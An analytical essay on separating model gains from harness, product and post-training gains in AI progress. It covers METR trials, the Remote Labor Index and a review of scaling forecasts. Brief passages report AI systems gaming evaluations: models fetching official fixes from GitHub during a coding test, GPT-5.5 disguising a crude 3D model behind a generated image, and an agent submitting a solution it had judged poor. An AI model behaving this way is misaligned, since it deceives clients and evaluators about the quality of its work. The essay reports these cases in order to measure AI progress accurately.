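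The benefit may not carry over to other software. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the original models' scores varied far less. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues varied the harness during training, using a test built on ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household. Agents trained in a minimal harness did much worse when the available tools changed, but training designed with the harness in mind improved results on both familiar and new tasks.

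Such training makes it impossible to divide the credit cleanly. In an invented example, a model scores 50% in harness A and 50% in harness B. After RL inside A, it scores 70% in A and 52% in B:

| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50% | 50% |
| After RL inside A | 70% | 52% |

Only the model has changed. A tester who uses harness A finds that the new model gains 20 points, and one who uses harness B finds a gain of 2. A third tester, who has only the new model, finds that it scores 18 points higher in A than in B and credits the harness, although neither harness has changed. All three measurements are correct. The 18-point difference appears only when the trained model runs in the harness it trained in.

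### What a fair test should disclose

A published score should at least come with the exact versions of the model, harness and test. Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require these, along with a fingerprint of the test environment that would reveal any later change to it. They also want each entry to include at least one run in which something other than the model changes.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with seven headings, which cover where the agent runs, its tools, its context and memory, its rules for retries and helper agents, what it records, how it checks its work, and what it may do without permission. They ask that any claim about whether the model or the harness caused a gain be based on tests of at least two models in two harnesses, with the same tasks, settings and stopping rules. They also ask that the results include the interaction between model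 and harness and how often the ranking of the models reverses.

Liu and Han suggest reporting a rerun of an unchanged system beside every difference. This matters most for small tests. They calculate that a true gap of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time in a test with 45 tasks, while a gap of 5 points would be significant four times in five with 445 tasks.

Testers also need to report token budgets, costs, reasoning settings and internet access. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. Otherwise, a harness with a better web tool could have seemed better at repairing code. Testers should also report any faults in the connection between harness and test, and their rule for rerunning or excluding the affected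 attempts.

Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing a model in the harness people will use to predict its ordinary performance, and taking the best score from several harnesses to find the most it can do. The developer would also have to disclose which harnesses it used during RL. None of the Harness Card's seven headings covers that, and outsiders can't reliably work it out by testing the finished model.

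## Evidence from products in use

In the harness tests described above, agents worked alone on fixed tasks. Most people who use AI instead choose what to ask for, read the reply and ask again, so a better-designed product can help them get more done even if it doesn't raise benchmark scores.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI made ChatGPT, which it launched on 30 November 2022, from an existing model. According to its announcement, the model was in the GPT-3.5 series and finished training in early 2022. Developers had been able to pay for access to an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020.

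The new part of ChatGPT's training used dialogues. People wrote examples in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies from the model. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train ChatGPT to give replies that would rank highly. It had used nearly the same method for InstructGPT earlier that year, with single instructions instead of dialogues. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, so this kind of training can matter more to users than a hundredfold difference in size.

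The interface changed too. OpenAI's earlier web page, the Playground, continued whatever text the user typed, offered technical settings and charged by the token once a trial credit ran out. ChatGPT was free and had a single message box. It also kept the conversation in the context, so a user who got a bad answer could just say what was wrong.

ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its launch, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million a month by January 2023. This growth doesn't show that the model was much more capable than its predecessors. Liam Fedus, a scientist at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that they differed little on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was easier to use. Two days before the launch, OpenAI had given developers access to text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model trained to follow instructions, and the public hardly noticed. The contrast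 suggests that dialogue training, a simpler interface and free access explain most of the difference in adoption, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. Many people also tried ChatGPT because others were talking about it.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang measured what people got done, rather than adoption, in an experiment with about 450 professionals. Those with access to ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. But the comparison group had no AI, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the interface.

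### Trials that change only the interface

A cleaner test gives people the same model in two designs, as Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did with GPT-4 and nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chat window, another with a tutor version that had hidden instructions to give hints instead of answers, and a third without AI. Compared with the third group, practice scores were 48% higher with the chat window and 127% higher with the tutor version. In a later exam without AI, the chat-window group scored 17% lower than the third group, while the tutor version caused little or no such drop.

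The model was the same, so the difference came from the design. Part of the gain came from extra information, because the tutor's instructions included the correct solution to each problem, and GPT-4 often got the problems wrong by itself.

People using a model can also do worse than the model does alone. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. Users left out details or didn't act on good suggestions. Better product design might close some of that gap without retraining the models.

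### Coding agents and METR's reply

Many developers say Claude Code and Codex changed how they worked in 2025 more than new models did. Some have criticised METR for measuring time horizons without these tools.

METR (2026) replied with the harness comparison described earlier, in which neither product clearly beat METR's own simple harnesses. METR had also found no major improvement in earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These results are good evidence that the two products don't let a model complete much longer tasks on its own.

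An agent may do better when a person supervises it. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, identified its solution as poor only at the last step, and submitted it anyway. A developer watching the run might have intervened sooner. A product that makes it easy to see and redirect the agent's work could save hours of human time without changing the time horizon.

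The release dates make the developers' claim hard to test by looking back. Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025, together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In November it released Claude Opus 4.5 alongside a major update to Claude Code, and many developers described a sudden improvement. The improvement they described could have come from the new model, the new software, or the months they had had to learn how to use coding agents.

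### METR's randomised trial and its follow-up

METR's 2025 trial measured how AI tools affected the speed of 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks they intended to do in their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. When AI was allowed, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

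A follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Developers | Period | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original group | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

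A task that takes 10 hours without AI would take 11.9 hours with it in the first row and 8.2 in the second. Both of the later intervals include zero, so this apparently large change in less than a year is uncertain.

METR also considers the later results unreliable, mainly because of self-selection. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

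A single missing task of that kind can hide the whole effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All eleven take 40 hours by hand and 22 with AI, a saving of 45%. If the developer leaves out the long task, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. But it had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off people who would have joined the first trial.

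Even a perfect trial of this design would measure the combined effect of the model, the software and the user's skill. Fewer than half of the developers in the first trial had used Cursor before, and the only one with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI. The 10 who returned had newer models, better agents and more experience. To isolate the software's effect, METR would have to randomly assign developers to an editor assistant or a coding agent running the same model, and give both groups time to learn.

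### How much time seven people saved

Because so many developers no longer want to work without AI, METR tried a method that needs no such comparison group. It analysed 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026, and calculated

time savings factor = estimated hours without AI / hours spent with AI

For the numerator, GPT-5 estimated from a summary of each session how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. For the denominator, METR added up the 10-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. The factor ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

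METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain. For the 34 sessions that staff judged themselves, GPT-5's estimates were usually higher than theirs. People also use Claude Code for jobs they would otherwise skip. In one person's sample, such jobs made up about 47% of the estimated hours. If somebody did 40 hours' worth of work in 10, but 47% of it was worth nothing to them, the useful gain would be 2.1-fold instead of fourfold. Time spent on other work reduces the gain further. In METR's example, a researcher who spends half the day in meetings and the other half coding four times as fast produces 2.5 times as much overall.

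The differences between the seven people's factors are more informative about product design than the size of the factors. All seven used the same product in the same month, so new releases can't explain much of a ninefold difference. The person with the highest factor kept an average of at least 2.3 main agents working at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running several agents in parallel needs no change to the model. METR's randomised trial had developers work on one task at a time, so it would have missed most of this benefit. But nobody assigned the seven people to their ways of working, and the most productive person may have had tasks that were easier to split up.

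The evidence from larger groups is weaker. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed.

Counts of code avoid that problem but have others. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents must have at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Epoch AI applied the transcript method to OpenAI's public Codex code and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work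 that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided. Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI get new models and new agent software as soon as they exist, so we can't tell from their rising output whether the models or the software raised it.

### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI system can replace a freelancer on a whole project, rather than measuring people's productivity. Its 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and sound editing. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The index excludes work that requires talking to the client or being part of a team. Three people compare the system's files with the professional's, and a project counts as automated if most of them think a reasonable client would accept the system's work as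 at least equally good.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the projects (2.5%). In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, or about 99. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers the period in between and shows that much more than the model had changed by July 2026.

| Model or agent | Harness | Projects automated |
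|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | Scale AI's harness for using a computer by screen | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | OpenHands, which works through a command line | 1.7% |
| Manus (2025) | Its own | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Codex with screen use and a critic | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | Claude Code with screen use and a critic | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | The same, with three times the budget | 15.8% |

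(The first published score for Fable 5 was 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, that figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test.)

For the last three rows, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics chip when needed. The budget was $50 of computation per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The critic is a second agent that opens the finished files, compares them with the client's brief and sends the work back until it approves the work or the budget runs out.

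Some of the failures of 2025 seem preventable with such a set-up. Mazeika and colleagues found that 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted or unusable files and 36% were incomplete. One video, for example, lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. A critic that opens every file should catch many of these problems. Poor quality, which affected 46%, is harder to fix without a better model.

An AI critic is limited because judging work takes the same skills as doing it. In a test by the Center for AI Safety, an AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 hid a crude 3D model of a bathroom behind a realistic picture from an image generator. A judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model.

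Comparisons of models in the same set-up suggest that better models account for a large part of the rise. In July, Fable 5 automated nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the same harness, though its larger budget may have helped. In Anthropic's November results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21%, roughly half of Fable 5.2's score. By contrast, GPT-5, the only model that Mazeika and colleagues ran in two harnesses, succeeded on four projects in one and two in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

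The software's contribution could still be large. Neither GPT-5 harness of 2025 had a critic or the resources of the 2026 set-up, and tests on a model that fails nearly everything can't measure the benefit of better software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 automated 2.1% of the projects in 2025. Running it with the tools, budget and critic of July 2026 would show how much they add to an older model. If it still scored around 2%, the new set-up would help only newer models. A score near 8% would mean that software and resources alone could have produced a rise as large as the one from Manus to Opus 4.8.

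## How forecasts from each view have fared

Dated forecasts test these views better than later explanations do, because a gain that has already happened is easy to explain in several ways. A forecaster has to commit to a view of what drives progress before anyone knows the result. Between 2022 and 2025, several well-known people made such forecasts, mostly about whether pretraining would keep producing gains.

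### Forecasts that pretraining was running out

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that the era of "giant models" was ending and that "we'll make them better in other ways". He cared about capability, not parameter counts, and was happy to get it from a smaller model or several small ones working together (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*). The Decoder reports that he compared the race for parameters to the race for faster chips in the 1990s and 2000s, when manufacturers advertised clock speed long after it had stopped being a good guide to performance. Meyer suspected that cost also mattered, since GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million to train.

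Altman's forecast held up well for more than two years. Most leading models up to late 2025 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, and OpenAI's largest gains came from reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI soon replaced. But Altman was partly describing his own company's plans, so his success is less impressive than an outsider's would be. It is also hard to check whether 2026's models are "giant", because the leading laboratories rarely publish parameter counts.

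In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Many readers concluded that AI progress had stalled. According to a Redwood Research essay, most of the reports attributed the disappointing results to a shortage of good data, but the public evidence was equally consistent with small gains from further pretraining even on good data. The essay adds that better filtering could itself cause these small gains, because the text left after a developer has picked out the best is less useful.

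The reports of a wall were accurate about OpenAI, whose pretraining loss was almost flat at the time, but they were wrong as a forecast. Cotra and Denain found that pretraining recovered in early 2026, and overall progress had already sped up with the arrival of reasoning models. Kaplan's curve for Anthropic has no comparable pause, which supports gw's view that the problem was largely specific to OpenAI.

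Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, made the best-known argument that scaling was hitting a wall. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing but data does not, since there is only one internet. He named agents, synthetic data and more computation per answer as possible successors. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been the age of scaling and that AI was now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers".

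OpenAI's loss began its steep fall about three months later. Sutskever was wrong if he meant that pretraining would stop yielding large gains, but he may well have been right if he meant that new ideas would matter more than bigger runs, because Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability. The phrase "as we know it" allows both readings. His dates do too, because he told Reuters in November 2024 that the 2010s were the age of scaling, and a year later he assigned most of that decade to research.

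### The sceptics

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the measures improving with scale did not capture "genuine comprehension", and that progress would require combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols. GPT-4, released a year later, scored far higher than GPT-3.5 on the US bar exam. In November 2024 Marcus took the reports about Orion as confirmation that language models had "reached a point of diminishing returns", just as progress on the capability indexes was accelerating.

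His forecast of a wall was therefore wrong twice. His premise was partly right, because a model that writes and runs Python does combine a neural network with symbolic software, and this helps a great deal on some tasks. But the best models now answer most of Humanity's Last Exam without tools, so that ability doesn't depend on the combination he recommended.

In *AI Scaling Myths* (June 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a narrower claim, that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They pointed out that scaling laws predict loss, not the abilities users care about, that developers were running short of good data, and that the market was pushing them towards smaller, cheaper models. The last point described 2024 and 2025 well. The main claim has not been tested, because no leading laboratory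 has relied on scaling alone. Even a 2026 system that met anyone's definition of AGI would also have relied on RL, tools and better data.

That December, they and Benedikt Ströbl also argued that it was too early to declare model scaling dead. This cautious view has held up better than the confident statements on either side.

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made the most detailed forecast from the other side. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher. He reasoned in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

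- Training compute had grown by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year (roughly threefold), and large investments would continue this.
- Better algorithms added about another 0.5 a year.
- "Unhobbling" came on top. This was his word for removing obvious limits on what a trained model can do, through chain of thought, tools, harnesses, longer context and better post-training.

At those rates, compute and algorithms together add four orders of magnitude in four years. His best guess was about five, with a range of three to six. Reaching five would require compute to grow faster than its trend. He counted 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so he expected another jump of similar size by the end of 2027. He left unhobbling out of the sum because he could not put it on the same scale, though he thought its gains were roughly as large.

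The forecast was most accurate about unhobbling. He complained that models still mostly didn't think before they spoke, couldn't use a computer and couldn't work alone for days, and he suggested that some RL might teach them to plan and correct their own errors. OpenAI released o1 three months later. He estimated that 2024 models could think for the equivalent of a few minutes, and he counted a working week as a thousandfold increase. According to Faisal's report, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a week, though this doesn't measure how long the model thinks.

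Training compute for the best models grew more slowly than he expected. Epoch AI notes that the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year but didn't produce the best models. His trend implies about an 18-fold increase in the two and a half years after GPT-4, but most leading models used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. The trend implies a nearly 70-fold increase by late 2026, but most of that year's Claude models took under 10^26 operations, at most 12 times his lowest estimate for GPT-4. Models still improved quickly, so the gains he couldn't quantify, or better algorithms than he expected, must have made up the difference.

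The forecast deadline for AI research is still a year away, but early results are available. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Its estimates range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4-fold when other laboratories' models are included. Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

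Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judges that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", meaning progress at twice the best rate from before AI contributed much. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this is several months ahead of the scenario in the forecast *AI 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) nostalgebraist's explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later than OpenAI. If that is right, AI assistance accounts for less of the speed-up.

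This evidence makes Aschenbrenner's conclusion look much more plausible than it did to most readers in 2024, but it doesn't yet show that a model can do a researcher's whole job. His phrase "strikingly plausible" doesn't give a probability, so his forecast would be hard to score even if it clearly failed in 2027.

### How forecasters combine the components

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces forecasts like Aschenbrenner's sum to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who estimated how many operations per second a brain performs and predicted when computers would match it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated the compute needed to *train* a brain-like system. She also used effective compute to account for algorithmic progress, and reached a median date of 2050.

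The usual calculation today is

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × software progress × gain from post-training and tools

If compute grows fourfold and software improves threefold in a year, effective compute grows 12-fold. Tools with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 raise that to 24-fold. Forecasters who work in orders of magnitude get the same answer by adding logarithms (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.4). When forecasters measure the gain from tools in benchmark points instead, they add it to the predicted score. This works only if the tools help every model equally, and the tests of search and harnesses showed that they don't.

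The forecaster must also decide how long each factor will keep growing. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, for example, caps software progress and slows its growth to zero as it approaches the cap. But the default range for that cap comes from an internal poll.

### Counting the same gain twice

The formula works only if the three factors don't overlap, and they often do. Suppose a forecaster expects training compute to grow fourfold a year and multiplies that by Epoch AI's best guess for software progress, which is 10-fold a year. If the forecaster then multiplies by another threefold a year for post-training, the forecast counts post-training twice, because Epoch AI's figure already includes it.

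| | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 4 × 10 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Post-training counted twice: 4 × 10 × 3 | 120 | 14,400 |

After two years, the compute forecast is nine times too high. At the average slope that Ho and colleagues measured, that error corresponds to about a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

It is easy to count the same gains twice when combining forecasts. Greenblatt's figure of 16-fold yearly growth in effective compute already includes RL, longer context and harnesses, because he counts them as algorithmic progress. Aschenbrenner's figure leaves them out. Adding Aschenbrenner's unhobbling to Greenblatt's growth rate therefore counts RL twice.

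RL has also moved from the unhobbling factor to training compute. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought a small amount of RL might be enough, so it made sense to class it as unhobbling. A year later Greenblatt guessed that OpenAI had used about as much compute on RL for o3 as on pretraining GPT-4. At that scale, RL is a large part of training compute, and a forecaster who counts it there can't also count its full benefit as a separate gain.

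### SaferAI's forecast of post-training gains

SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, has made the most explicit attempt to deal with overlap. It wanted to know how fast added tools improve a fixed model, because a stolen or published model can keep becoming more dangerous as people add tools to it. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Eli Lifland, Joel Becker and Simeon Campos, addresses this question, starting from Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gains.

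They first reduced each gain to a value for an "average task". WebGPT, a model trained to answer questions with a web browser, had a gain of about 20 on question answering but less elsewhere, so they gave it 8. Then they discounted each later technique for its overlap with earlier ones by raising its gain to a power between 0 and 1. RETRO, the retrieval model, had a gain of 2 and much in common with WebGPT, so its power was 0.2:

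8 × 2^0.2 ≈ 9, where simple multiplication gives 16

Adding Toolformer's gain of 7, discounted by raising it to the power of 0.3, brought the combined gain from all the tools to 16. Without discounts, the product of the gains would be 112.

They did the same for prompting, harnesses, ways of choosing among solutions, and data. To combine the five totals, they kept the largest as it was, raised the second largest to the power 0.6, the third to the power 0.6², and so on, then multiplied the results. By late 2023 the totals were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which combine to about 45,000. Multiplying them without these exponents gives about 860 million. The combined gain grew about tenfold a year.

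The growth estimate depends heavily on the discounts, which were guesses. Changing the 0.6 discount to 0.3 lowers growth to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, or about fourfold, and changing it to 0.8 raises growth to 1.6 orders of magnitude, or about 40-fold. The one direct check contradicted the expectation that two agent methods, ReAct and LATS, would overlap heavily. On HotpotQA, the pair's gain was about 1,800, slightly more than the 1,600 that full multiplication predicts.

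They acknowledged other weaknesses. Nobody has defined the average task, and researchers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their method works best, which inflates the gains. Newer methods also use more computation per answer, so part of the trend comes from extra computation. A compute-equivalent gain can also be enormous just because scaling does little for that task. They asked readers not to take the trend too seriously, called for experiments that combine several enhancements on one model, and tentatively recommended forecasting performance directly.

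Nobody has checked the forecast since. Doing so would require running a 2023 model with the tools and harnesses of 2026 and comparing it with larger models that lack them. If the trend had continued for three years, these additions would improve the old model as much as a thousandfold increase in its training compute. The year-old release of Claude Code did as well as the current one at fixing bugs, which makes so large a gain hard to believe for that task, although that test changed only the harness.

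### Two forecasts from 2025

In the comments under his May 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that harnesses probably wouldn't matter much in future, because developers could get most of the same benefit by giving a model a few general tools and a lot of RL. A commenter objected that the search company Perplexity had come close to OpenAI's Deep Research within about two weeks, which left little time for training a model. On Humanity's Last Exam, Perplexity's system scored about 21% and Deep Research 27%. Greenblatt replied that his claim about past gains concerned only general autonomous software engineering, and that harnesses had helped in narrower fields.

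His guess has held up fairly well in that field. METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own simple harnesses, and Willison (2026) credited the surge in coding ability of late 2025 to two new models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The guess looks weaker on broader office and everyday tasks, where strong models' scores still typically vary by 8 to 10 points between harnesses. He also said that harnesses might matter once AI systems wrote many of them. An automated search found a better harness for GPT-5.4, which suggests that this may be starting to happen.

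In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 had used less. It reasoned that post-training would soon take up too much of the compute budget to grow without raising the total, and that OpenAI had many more chips on the way. It warned that a shortage of pretraining data or RL environments could prevent this increase.

GPT-6 Astra came out in 2026, but OpenAI's loss chart has no compute figures, and a lower loss doesn't prove that the training run was larger. The low compute of the 2026 Claude models shows that a company could reach the frontier without the increase Epoch AI expected, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI did. The forecast remains unresolved until someone has a reliable estimate of GPT-6's compute.

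### What the record is worth

The premise with the best record is that developers would find large gains outside bigger pretraining runs. Altman and Aschenbrenner both relied on it, although they disagreed about giant models. The premise that pretraining had stalled was right about OpenAI for roughly two years, but the inference that AI progress would therefore stall too was wrong throughout. Forecasters could have avoided that error by treating pretraining as only one of several sources of progress.

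These forecasts provide less evidence than they seem to. Altman's remark, the reports about Orion, Sutskever's speech and Marcus's reply to the reports are closer to one test than four, because they all concern the same flat stretch in one company's pretraining. They are also famous, and people remember bold forecasts that proved clearly right or wrong much better than cautious ones that were roughly correct, such as the warning that it was too early to declare scaling dead.

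Citing only the memorable misses can make either side look foolish. Aschenbrenner does this with MATH, a set of competition math problems. Its creators wrote in 2021 that relying on larger budgets and models alone would be impractical and that the field would probably need new algorithms. Forecasters expected slow progress. A year later the best score had risen from about 5% to 50%, and Aschenbrenner concludes that one should "never bet against deep learning". But the model that reached 50% was Minerva, and much of its score came from extra training and from choosing the most common answer across many attempts. The forecasters badly underestimated the speed of progress, but the result didn't refute the creators' premise that scale alone wouldn't be enough.

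A fairer record would start from a list of forecasts drawn up before the results were known, each with a date, a probability and a measure that could prove it wrong. Pachocki's prediction of further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 partly meets this standard. OpenAI can check the loss, but the prediction doesn't specify the abilities.
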